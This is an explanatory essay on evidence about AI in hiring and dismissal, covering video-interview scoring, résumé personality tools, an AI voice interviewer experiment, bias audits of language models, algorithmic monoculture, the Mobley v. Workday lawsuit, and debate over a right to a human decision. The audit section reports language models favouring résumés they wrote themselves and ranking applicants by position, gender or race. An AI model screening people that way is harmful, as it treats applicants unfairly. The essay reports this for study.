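- **Features.** Earlier research that Hickman and colleagues review found that people who call themselves emotionally stable speak faster and pause less. A model could therefore learn to treat pauses as a sign of instability, but an applicant may pause because she is speaking her third language or because she stammers.
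- **Labels.** The model learns the raters' opinions, including any prejudice they share.
- **Use.** Some vendors let employers ask different questions from those in the training interviews. An answer about a difficult customer and an answer about career plans may bring out different behaviour in the same person.

Facial features carry a particular risk for disabled and neurodivergent applicants. In the research on interviews, agreeable people made more eye contact and had friendlier expressions. An autistic applicant who looks away in order to think could lose points for agreeableness, and so could someone whose face is partly paralysed. How many points would depend on the tool, and an employer could find out only by testing it on such people. (The EU bans most software that infers emotions at work from faces or voices.)

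Software that looks fair on average can still disadvantage some groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, describes an audit of a partly automated job-matching system with about 497,000 records of candidates and vacancies. The overall results looked equal across groups, but they hid disparities by age, salary and particular combinations of characteristics. Vendors often have data on too few disabled applicants to check the results for them separately.

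Hickman and colleagues trained and tested their models on 1,073 people in three sets of mock interviews, and used another 99 people to check whether scores were stable between interviews. The models trained on people's descriptions of themselves showed little evidence of reliability or validity. But scores from the models trained on observers' ratings consistently agreed with observers' ratings in sets of interviews not used in training, and they predicted academic results. The evidence on the stability of these scores was mixed.

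The software seems to have learned to predict the impression a person makes. This may be useful for jobs that consist of making impressions. But the impression someone makes in an interview is different from how they behave months into a job, and academic results are only loosely related to job performance. The interviewees were also students and online workers with no job at stake.

Older studies in their review support the same conclusion. In one, a model using 939 video résumés from YouTube accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in observers' ratings of extraversion, but only 3 per cent for conscientiousness. In another, a model using 10,000 clips reached 54 per cent for conscientiousness. Each of those clips lasted 15 seconds, which is too short to find out whether a stranger keeps promises, so the model must have been predicting first impressions.

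### Glasses, a bookshelf and a text in German

Some of the best-known tests of hiring software used simple tricks. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of a bill on automated decisions at work, people testing video interview tools raised their scores by putting on glasses or adding books to the shelf behind them. The journalist Hilke Schellmann answered one tool's prompt by reading out an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German and still got consistently high scores. The paper she co-wrote with Rhea and others mentions phone interview software that gave her a score for "English competency" when she spoke only German or Chinese.

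These trials can't establish how often such tools misjudge ordinary applicants, because few applicants would read from an encyclopaedia in an interview. But a tool that gives high marks to an irrelevant answer in the wrong language is clearly not scoring what the applicant said about the job. The effect of glasses on scores is more worrying in practice, because many applicants wear them and wouldn't think to complain.

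In a more systematic test, Rhea and colleagues audited Humantic AI and Crystal between November 2020 and September 2021. Both products predicted an applicant's personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. The researchers collected documents from 94 graduate students in New York and changed one thing at a time, such as the file format, keeping everything else as similar as they could.

Crystal gave identical results when the researchers resubmitted the same files a month later. But when they saved the résumés as PDFs instead of plain text, the correlation between the two sets of scores fell to 0.82–0.92, depending on the trait. Using a PDF roughly doubled the "steadiness" score for two students and roughly halved it for two others.

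Humantic AI's scores barely changed with the file format, with correlations above 0.98, but they varied much more with the source of the text. The correlation between scores from students' résumés and scores from their LinkedIn profiles was as low as 0.09 for "dominance". Humantic's scores roughly followed a bell curve, so the pairwise formula implies that, of two students, the one with the higher dominance score from a résumé would also have the higher score from LinkedIn about 53 per cent of the time. Crystal did somewhat better, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.53.

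Both products let employers rank one applicant's résumé against another's LinkedIn profile, which assumes that the source makes no difference. A vendor could object that the two are different texts, so their scores ought to differ a little. That objection would be fair if employers compared résumés only with other résumés.

The audit also found that when a résumé contained an email address and a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI stored the connection between them and assigned the same personality profile to any later document with that address, even one that was otherwise blank. In one case, the address belonged to someone a student had listed as a reference.

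Humantic AI advertised an accuracy "between 80-100%" and Crystal 80 per cent, but neither explained much about what it had measured. Both used a personality model called DiSC, whose publisher advises against using it to screen applicants. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. They didn't compare scores with job performance, but the scores were unstable enough to support that conclusion without it. The sample was small, and everyone in it studied technical subjects. Both products may also have changed completely since 2021, so the audit is better evidence about vendors' claims than about what employers can buy today.

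### Language models as judges

A large language model doesn't need most of the processing described above, because it can rate an applicant's patience directly from the transcript. It would probably detect that an answer was a Wikipedia article in German. If the model receives only text, glasses or a bookshelf in the background also can't raise an applicant's score.

This removes some old faults but leaves the three questions unanswered. The score might change even if the employer submits the same transcript twice with the same instruction. Without training labels, the rating has no established link to performance in this particular job until someone compares the ratings with how the people hired did at work.

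Research on this is slower than the technology. *Can Large Language Models Assess Personality from Asynchronous Video Interviews?* (2025) evaluates the validity, reliability and fairness of personality ratings by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 685 participants. Employers in late 2026 have far more capable models, which may well be better at this, but a model that rates transcripts is still limited to the information in them. *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?* (Hickman, Tay and Woo, 2025) examines whether software can assess cognitive ability from an interview. Those assessments could at least be checked against a firmer standard, since tests of cognitive ability already exist.

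### An AI interviewer and 70,000 applications

The strongest evidence in favour of AI interviews comes from the Philippines. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff for large American and European firms. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and the researchers randomly divided the 67,056 eligible ones into three groups. They assigned 13,557 applicants to human recruiters and 40,103 to an AI voice agent called Anna, and let the remaining 13,396 choose between the two.

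Recruiters and Anna worked from the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. A full interview lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Applicants who completed the interview then took a test of language and analytical skills.

In all three groups, human recruiters reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results, scored the interview from one to three, and made the hiring decision. Anna told applicants at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would decide.

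| Out of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still had the job a month later | 46 | 54 |

In relative terms, offers rose by 12 per cent, starts by 18 per cent and one-month retention by 17 per cent. With this many applicants, the increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. In a survey, 61 per cent of PSG's recruiters had predicted that AI-led interviews would be of lower quality, and only 15 per cent had predicted more offers.

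Applicants didn't seem to mind Anna. In the group with a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI, though the procedure may have raised that figure. Anyone who didn't choose in time got a call from Anna, which explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. Those who picked the AI had lower average test scores than those who picked a person. In a separate survey, applicants found the AI interviews less natural but were about as likely to recommend the company, and reports of gender discrimination fell from 6.0 to 3.3 per cent. Only 14 per cent of recipients completed the survey, so these answers are weaker evidence than the hiring figures. About 5 per cent of AI interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to a machine, and 7 per cent because the system failed.

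Jabarian and Henkel attribute the increase in offers to Anna collecting better information. Half of its interviews covered at least nine topics, while the median for human recruiters was five. Anna's interviews also had more back-and-forth and fewer replies that only signalled agreement, both of which are associated with offers when a person does the interview. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel argue that recruiters add noise by asking questions in different ways, and that an AI agent reduces this noise while still adapting to each applicant.

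The transcripts suggest a second explanation. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because they had ruled the applicant out, for example for living too far away. About 7 per cent of Anna's interviews ended this way. If recruiters sometimes gave up too soon, some applicants may have got an offer simply because Anna kept going.

The experiment also changed whether the recruiter judging an interview had conducted it. Recruiters judged their own interviews after conducting them, but judged Anna's from recordings, and they knew which interviews were hers. They gave Anna's applicants higher interview scores, mostly by moving people from low to medium, and relied more on the language test when deciding. Perhaps people judge more generously, or more carefully, when they didn't conduct the interview. A fourth group, with one recruiter asking the questions and another deciding,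 would have separated this effect from the effect of changing the interviewer.

Of the people who started work, about 82 per cent were still there a month later in both groups. The gain in retention therefore came entirely from more people getting an offer and turning up. That is still a good result for PSG, because it hired more people without lowering the share who stayed. In the newer version, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the workers hired. But these results are not evidence that Anna's interviews picked out people who fitted the job better.

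*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* points out that these were entry-level customer service jobs at one company in one country. PSG offered a job to anyone above a quality bar, whereas a hospital hiring a head nurse might have to choose the best of six candidates. PSG had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian accepted an unpaid post there as Chief AI Economist.

The experiment is good evidence that software can hold a conversation in which social skills might show. It did not test whether software can judge those skills, because Anna never rated anyone. In Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, Jabarian says it is "not yet possible" to hand the more nuanced evaluation of candidates entirely to AI. The human part of the work may even have grown, since eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters needed about twice as long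 to review the notes of AI-led interviews.

An employer that let Anna decide without recruiters would be running a different system, and nobody could predict its results from this study. To test that system fairly, PSG could have the software and a recruiter each judge every interview, then hire a random share of the applicants on whom they disagree. If PSG hired only the applicants the software recommended, it would again have no outcomes for the people it rejected.

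AI interviews can also affect who gets hired by discouraging some applicants from completing them. In *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI interviews that end in a written report for the recruiter, all 4,323 applicants for four jobs were invited to a 30-to-40-minute interview, and only 1,108 completed it. Those who finished may have wanted the job more or had more free time. The researchers therefore ran one experiment in which every applicant had already finished the interview and only the information shown to the recruiter varied. An employer that compares its hires before and after introducing such a tool has no such control, and could easily credit the software's judgment for an improvement that came from the applicants' persistence.

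### "Against Predictive Optimization"

Some critics think better tools would not solve the problem. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They went through 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications, and examined eight closely. One of the eight was the hiring platform HireVue, which they describe as predicting how successful candidates would be after joining a firm, in order to decide whom to interview or hire.

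They identify seven flaws, which look like this in hiring:

1. **A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision.** A program may rightly predict that an applicant will struggle for two months, when the sensible response is to hire and train her.
2. **The program predicts the wrong thing.** Staying for a month is easy to record, but it is not the same as doing the job well.
3. **The training data don't match the real setting.** The applicants, the questions or the job may be different.
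4. **Nobody can predict people's lives very accurately.** How someone performs depends partly on a future manager, an illness or a divorce.
5. **The program works worse for some groups**, and adjusting the algorithm doesn't remove the underlying inequality.
6. **People need a way to contest the decision**, and providing one uses up much of the promised saving.
7. **People adapt to the measure**, for instance by buying a bookshelf.

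Because these flaws are so common and so hard to engineer away, Wang and colleagues would treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer can explain how it avoids them. In their February 2023 draft, they called predictive optimization presumptively illegitimate. In the version published in 2024, they instead made the more testable claim that it fails "on its own terms", meaning that it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise.

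Two vendors advertised high accuracy for personality scores that changed with the file format or the source. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, a program that predicts sepsis. Its maker claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the chance that a program ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random one who doesn't. When other researchers tested the program in 2021, they found an AUC of 0.63.

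In the voice interview experiment, Anna made no predictions and people made the decisions, so the experiment falls outside the definition and is not a counterexample. It suggests a use of AI that avoids several of the objections. The software asks the questions, and the applicant gets a recording that she and the employer can review if she contests the result.

The résumé simulation by Li, Raymond and Bergman is better counterevidence. In it, the conventional model easily beat the recruiters at picking people the company would have hired. The model still had the second flaw, because it predicted the company's own preferences among applicants. But it shows that such a system can do well at the task it was given, so the claim that predictive optimization fails on its own terms can't hold for every case.

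Reversing the burden of proof only for software is also a problem. The employer still has to fill the vacancy, and a manager who chooses between two applicants is also predicting their future, without knowing about illnesses or divorces to come either. At least the first four flaws apply to her too. Suppose her judgments correlate with job performance at 0.2 and a program's at 0.3. She would pick the better of two applicants 56 per cent of the time, and the program would do so 60 per cent of the time. An employer could reasonably prefer the program, even though it would pick the worse applicant in 40 of every 100 pairs.

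Wang and colleagues' argument is stronger where software differs from a manager. A manager's odd dislike of a certain kind of voice affects the people she interviews, while the same fault in a widely used program affects applicants at every firm that buys it. A firm with thousands of vacancies gains a little from each slightly better guess, but a rejected applicant sees only her own case, so she can't tell whether she was one of the 40.

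Putting the burden of proof on the vendor is also practical, because the vendor has the data and the applicant doesn't. *AI cannot predict the future*, a post by the paper's authors, lists 27 questions based on the seven flaws for people who want to challenge a system or check their own. To test a tool that is supposed to score patience, an employer could start by submitting two versions of the same interview, with the applicant wearing glasses in only one.

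## Would a human manager decide better?

An employer that gives up a bad hiring tool will probably leave the choice to a manager. Psychologists have compared expert judgment with simple formulas since at least 1943, and the formulas have usually done better.

### Formulas against experts

Suppose an applicant takes a reasoning test, fills in a personality questionnaire, attends an interview and works through a tray of memos as a practical exercise. To turn the four results into one judgment, the employer can have an expert look them over and form an overall impression, or it can use the same weights to add up every applicant's results.

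In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 17 studies, with 25 samples of workers and students, that had tried both a formula and expert judgement. The comparison was fair to the experts, who had all the information the formula used and in many cases more. They also knew the job and the organisation.

| Outcome | Correlation with formula | Correlation with expert judgment |
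|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and potential for it | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formula, with its correlation of 0.44, would pick the better performer in about 65 of every 100 pairs of applicants. The experts would do so in about 59.

The formulas' advantage in predicting job performance may be smaller than the table suggests. The paper lists nine samples for that outcome, and the plain average of the formulas' correlations is 0.43. Giving larger samples more weight, as the paper's method requires, lowers that average to about 0.38, while the experts' average stays at 0.28. A 1974 study pulls the plain average up with two samples of 91 and 35 people, both with very large gaps between the formulas and the experts. With the weighting, the formulas would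 be about a third better than the experts, rather than more than half, as the paper claims. They still beat the experts in all nine samples. Five of the nine formulas gave every score equal weight, and those beat the experts by 0.07 to 0.12.

Experts seem to predict less accurately than formulas because they are inconsistent. An assessor may give a lot of weight to one applicant's work history and little to the next one's, and most of these adjustments make the prediction worse. Kuncel and colleagues review earlier research showing that a formula predicts better than an expert even when it only applies the average weight that expert gives each piece of information. Experts' insights beyond what a formula captures add almost nothing to accuracy.

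Kuncel and colleagues argued in 2013 that a formula keeps most of its accuracy when a job changes, unless a quality that used to help starts to do harm, and that nobody had recorded such a reversal. They were answering defenders of expert judgment, who say that a formula goes out of date when the job changes, whereas a person can adapt. Their argument is less reassuring for work that AI is now changing quickly, because they were writing about jobs that had changed slowly.

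### Managers who overrule a test

A manager may still know something the test doesn't measure, such as that an applicant would get on well with the team. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines whether managers use such knowledge well, based on 15 firms that introduced a job test when hiring low-skilled service workers. In an earlier summary of the same research, Li and colleagues add that 131 locations received the test at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that didn't yet.

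People hired using a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red stayed in the job about 15 per cent longer than people hired without it. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner. If they had made the exceptions because they spotted hidden talent, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires.

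The researchers had outcomes for some applicants whom managers initially passed over, because a few green applicants were hired later at the same location. These applicants stayed longer than the yellow applicants whom managers had chosen over them. This partly avoids the selective labels problem.

Length of stay is a proxy for the quality of a hire, although it matters a great deal to firms that spend weeks training people who soon leave. The result is also an average, so although managers overruled the test too often, some of their exceptions were probably right. A firm that allowed a few well-argued exceptions might do better than one that allowed none.

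### Interviews and callbacks

How well a person judges applicants depends heavily on how the employer runs the interview. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a set scale. In an unstructured one, the interviewer chats and forms an impression. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) puts the correlation with job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. At those correlations, an interviewer would pick the better of two applicants about 64 per cent of the time with a structured interview and 56 per cent with an unstructured one. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Kuncel and colleagues, because they include corrections for imperfect data that Kuncel and colleagues did not make. Still, an employer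 unhappy with its managers' choices could gain a lot from a list of questions and a scoring sheet before it buys any software.

Recruiters also discriminate. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers send out fictitious applications that are alike except for details such as the name. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with typically Black names. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black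 applicants lost.

Large companies use screening software, so some of the rejections in the newer experiment may have come from a program. But people clearly discriminated before such programs existed, and programs can learn to discriminate from them. In 2015 Amazon abandoned an automated hiring system that was excluding women, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers had trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

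### Is a language model a formula?

Vendors like to cite this research. Deeper Signals, which sells assessments, describes modern AI hiring tools as "a sophisticated form of mechanical prediction" and cites Kuncel and colleagues. That description fits a program that adds up test scores much better than it fits a large language model reading résumés.

The formulas in those studies only had to combine a few existing scores, such as those from a reasoning test and an interview, using weights that anyone could read. A language model gets free text and has to work out what is relevant, how good it is and how much it should count, all in one step. The formulas did better largely because they treated every applicant in the same way, and a model loses that advantage if it rates the same career higher when it is described in different words.

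Several audits have tested this by changing only one detail of a résumé. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models prefer résumés they wrote to those written by people or by other models, even when the content is equally good. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Applicants can't know which model an employer uses, so who gets this advantage is largely a matter of luck. The researchers more than halved the preference with simple countermeasures.

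The order of the documents can affect a model's choice too. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), Rozado gave 22 models pairs of equally qualified CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and swapped the names in a second round. The models chose the woman about 57 per cent of the time. They chose the CV that came first in the prompt about 63 per cent of the time, whereas a fixed formula would ignore the order.

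Other audits disagree about which groups the models favour:

- Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found a preference for white-associated names in 85 per cent of their tests and for female names in only 11 per cent. They tested models that match texts by similarity and don't write answers.
- Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the opposite, with gaps of up to 12 per cent in interview rates in favour of Black and female applicants.
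- In *Age and Gender Distortion in Online Media and Large Language Models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT write and rate résumés. It made women younger and less experienced, and gave older men higher ratings.
- Iso and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, found that recent models had become less biased by gender and race when these were explicit, but still had a marked bias about where applicants had studied.

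Karvonen and Marks also help explain why a vendor's test and an outside audit can produce different results. In a bare test, an instruction not to discriminate removed the bias. The bias came back when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. They then reduced the gaps between groups to below 2.5 per cent by removing traces of race and gender from the model's internal calculations. An employer that rents a model over the internet usually can't do this, because it has no access to those calculations.

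These results don't show that language models discriminate more than recruiters, because the 12 per cent is the worst case in a laboratory and the 2.1 points are an average over real employers. None of the audits could check whether the people the models picked would have done the job well, and developers have since replaced most of the models. An employer therefore has to test its own model with its own instructions, and test it again whenever either changes.

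An employer could keep more of the formula's advantage by using the model only to extract facts from each résumé, such as years of experience and licences held, and then combining those facts with a fixed formula. Mistakes would be easier to find, because a person can check "six years as a nurse" against the résumé.

### When ten employers make the same mistake

A faulty program can do more harm than a prejudiced manager because it can repeat the same mistake across many cases or employers.

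Suppose 1,000 suitable people each apply to the same ten employers. In the first of three cases, ten managers decide separately, and each wrongly rejects 30 per cent of the applicants. In the other two cases, all ten employers use one system with the same settings.

| | Wrong rejections | Suitable people rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate managers, each wrong 30% of the time | 3,000 | almost certainly none |
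| One shared system, wrong 30% of the time | 3,000 | 300 |
| One shared system, wrong 20% of the time | 2,000 | 200 |

With separate managers, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is 0.3 to the power of ten, or about six in a million. With a shared system, anyone rejected by one employer is rejected by all ten. The better system in the last row makes a third fewer mistakes than the managers, and each employer that buys it gets better staff, but 200 people who could do the work can't get any of these jobs.

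Managers' errors are never fully independent, because managers share prejudices. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants have a trait that makes each manager 80 per cent likely to reject them, while the overall error rate stays at 30 per cent. About 11 people would then be rejected everywhere, which is a serious injustice to them but affects far fewer people than the 300 rejected under a shared system. The shared system is an extreme case, since real employers set different cut-offs and often train the software on their own data.

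Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person?*, propose a way to measure how much different systems fail the same people. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose two employers each wrongly reject 30 per cent of suitable people. If their errors were independent, 9 per cent of suitable people would be rejected by both. If they reject the same 30 per cent, the ratio is 3.3. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably had more failures in common. The effect of building on the same large model was less clear and depended on how developers had adapted it.

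Sharing a hiring algorithm can also hurt employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that hire from the same pool. Each can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own judgment. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire takes the next name on the same list and repeats any mistakes in the ranking. If the second firm judges for itself, it assesses the remaining applicants independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that each firm can be right to choose the algorithm, yet the two together can make worse hires than if neither had used it.

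### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering whether one company's software has disadvantaged applicants at hundreds of employers. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a finance degree, who has anxiety and depression. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use software from Workday, a large vendor of personnel systems. He says every application failed. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that he applied to Unum, an insurer, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the contract work he was already doing there.

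Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. His main argument is disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended it.

The court first had to decide whether job discrimination law applies to a software vendor. In January 2024 it dismissed the complaint but let Mobley amend it, according to the law firm Proskauer. He added new theories, and on 12 July Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on one of them. Federal law covers employers, their agents and employment agencies. Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers, as JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024) explains. But it could be an agent, because he had plausibly alleged that its customers let its software reject applicants or move them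 on to an interview. If vendors like Workday were not covered, an employer could escape the law by giving its hiring to someone else. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and a claim under California law that Workday had aided and abetted its customers.

At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling decided only that a vendor can be liable. The court has not yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

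On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people have to join individually. Workday objected that its customers can switch the features on and off and that the applicants' circumstances differ. According to Midpage's summary of the order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the use of one AI recommendation system was enough of a common policy for now. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

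Workday also argued that the federal law on age discrimination does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts for other parts of the country have agreed. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court could still end the age claims later. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early on, but Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to stop using the disparate impact theory. The federal government is therefore unlikely to help the plaintiffs, although the order does not bind private plaintiffs.

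In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for something much bigger, a class action over race, sex, age and disability that could include millions of applicants. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, the plaintiffs' experts found that Black applicants' rejections were more than 18 standard deviations from what chance would produce, and women's more than 15. Such numbers show that chance is not the explanation, but they give little indication of the size of the gap. If a million people in each of two groups applied and about 90 per cent were rejected, a difference of 0.8 percentage points between the groups' rejection rates would be enough to produce 18 standard deviations. With 10,000 in each group, the difference would have to be nearly eight points.

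The plaintiffs also point out that many rejections arrived within hours, often at night or at weekends, which suggests that no person had read the application. This is good evidence that the rejections were automated, but weaker evidence that the AI features were responsible, because a plain screening question about a licence or working hours can also reject someone at one in the morning.

Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The case concerns three features: one compares the skills in a résumé with the job advertisement, one grades how well an application fits the vacancy, and one searches a company's past applicants for people to suggest. Workday says that two companies built them on different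 data and that each customer configures them for itself. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it.

Most job applications everywhere end in rejection or silence, so only the rates of these outcomes would show whether Workday's disputed features made a difference. That weakens Workday's argument that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. But the same figures also help Workday. If fewer than a fifth of these employers used any of the features, and each had its own settings, the situation is very different from ten employers using one identical system.

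The court has not yet ruled on either request. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny. If Lin breaks up the age group, Workday wants her to dismiss the members' claims but leave them free to sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few would, because a single case costs far more than most applicants could recover. Few lawsuits of this kind have been filed so far, and experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, think one reason may be that many applicants don't know an employer used AI.

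### Which comparison matters

In most of this research, people and machines shared the work, so asking whether a machine or a manager decides better is too crude. In the studies that Kuncel and colleagues pooled, people often ran the interviews and exercises, and the formula only combined the results. Hoffman and colleagues studied managers who had a test score and could ignore it. In the Philippine call-centre experiment, software conducted the interviews and recruiters made the decisions. These results support giving particular parts of the work to a person or a machine, but none of them shows that a language model should read the applications and choose alone.

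An employer should compare its present process with the exact process that would replace it, including whatever people would still do. It should also compare the new process with an easy improvement to the old one, such as structured interviews with ratings combined by a fixed formula, which most employers could set up in a few weeks. That would be a much harder test of a vendor's product than a comparison with managers' unstructured chats. If many employers use the same product, someone also has to check whether it keeps rejecting the same people, because a count of errors won't show that.

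All of this evidence concerns hiring, and it applies poorly to dismissals for misconduct. Hiring requires an employer to predict how applicants will perform, which formulas do well, but a misconduct case requires the employer to establish what happened. The California committee describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to rate how safely people drove. The system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and some lost their bonuses. A better formula for combining those marks would not have helped, because the marks were wrong and somebody had to watch the video to find out what had happened.

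## Is a person owed a human decision even when the machine is accurate?

Somebody had to watch the delivery vans' videos because the software had misjudged what happened. Even if a system made fewer mistakes than any manager who could replace it, a worker could still object that nobody had listened to her, given her a proper reason, taken responsibility or cared what the decision would do to her. Better accuracy would not fully answer any of these objections.

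Most of the debate about a right to a human decision concerns courts and public agencies. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines the main justifications for such a right and concludes that none supports it in general. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that human judges offer something valuable that even accurate software would lack. EU data protection law already contains a version of the right, which a later section explains. Losing a job can harm a person more than many court rulings do, even though nobody expects an employer to hold a trial before turning down an applicant.

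How much the objections matter depends on the case. Two examples are an applicant for a call-centre job whose test score was too low, and an employee of ten years whom the software selects for dismissal because her ratings have fallen.

### A chance to explain

A worker may know something that nobody thought to record. Huq describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one found the mistake until one person took the trouble to look into it. In the call centre, the employee's ratings may have fallen because she was training two new colleagues between calls. Or she may have spent her nights in hospital with her son, in which case the same ratings would be a weaker basis for predicting her performance next year.

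Huq replies that a hearing also helps people who have no case. Those who appeal may simply be richer or better educated than those who don't, and a reviewer can't easily tell true stories from false ones. Suppose a system selects 100 people for dismissal and is wrong about ten of them, and all 100 appeal. If the reviewer reinstates eight of the ten, but also 15 of the 90 whom the employer had good grounds to dismiss, the number of wrong outcomes rises from ten to 17.

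That count gives both kinds of error equal weight. The hearings prevented eight wrongful dismissals but let 15 people keep jobs they should have lost, so they were worthwhile if a wrongful dismissal is at least about twice as bad as the opposite mistake. That is easy to accept when someone has built her life around a job for ten years, but harder in the applicant's case, because reversing her rejection may take the place from another applicant.

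The applicant has also already had one chance to present herself. A 15-minute conversation with each of the 950 people whose applications nobody read would take the employer about 237 hours, or six working weeks.

Huq would rather improve the data, because better data helps everyone, not only those who complain. An employer could start recording who trains new colleagues. But it can't list in advance everything that might matter, so it still needs a way to consider facts it didn't expect.

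But the listener need not be human. A language model could ask the employee why her ratings fell and might well understand the answer. If the purpose is only to get the facts right, she needs a hearing before someone or something that can change the result. Tasioulas thinks the hearing also has value in itself, because people may want their day in court even when they expect to lose. Huq suspects that the wish for a human listener may be little more than an "aesthetic preference".

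### Reasons that a worker can dispute

An explanation of a decision doesn't necessarily justify it. Tasioulas gives the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. The snow explains the program's answer but isn't a feature of the animal. An employer might likewise tell the employee that her score fell because she sent fewer messages. She can check the number, but nobody has yet claimed that the messages matter to her job. If the employer says instead that she hung up on four customers, she can dispute that, perhaps by replying that the line was faulty.

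Tasioulas also wants the stated reason to have played a part in the decision. After one program picks an employee to dismiss, a language model can write a persuasive justification that had no influence on the choice. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas criticises, would accept an AI judge whose written opinions persuade a panel of experts, however it reached its decisions.

Having a person sign each decision may not solve this problem. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on disputed unemployment benefits and for at least one human referee to review and sign each ruling. The plan was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee can judge in five minutes whether a draft sounds reasonable, but can hardly also read the hearing transcript and the evidence.

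Managers' reasons are not always better. Huq argues that human minds are about as opaque as machine-learning programs. A manager who dislikes an employee can always cite her ratings as the reason for a decision. In *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023), the British judge Lord Sales adds that developers can make an automated process leave a good audit trail, which could help in giving people reasons. A fixed rule about three late arrivals may be harsh, but it provides a clearer reason than many managers would. The demand for reasons is therefore an objection to opaque decisions and invented justifications, whether they come from a person or a program.

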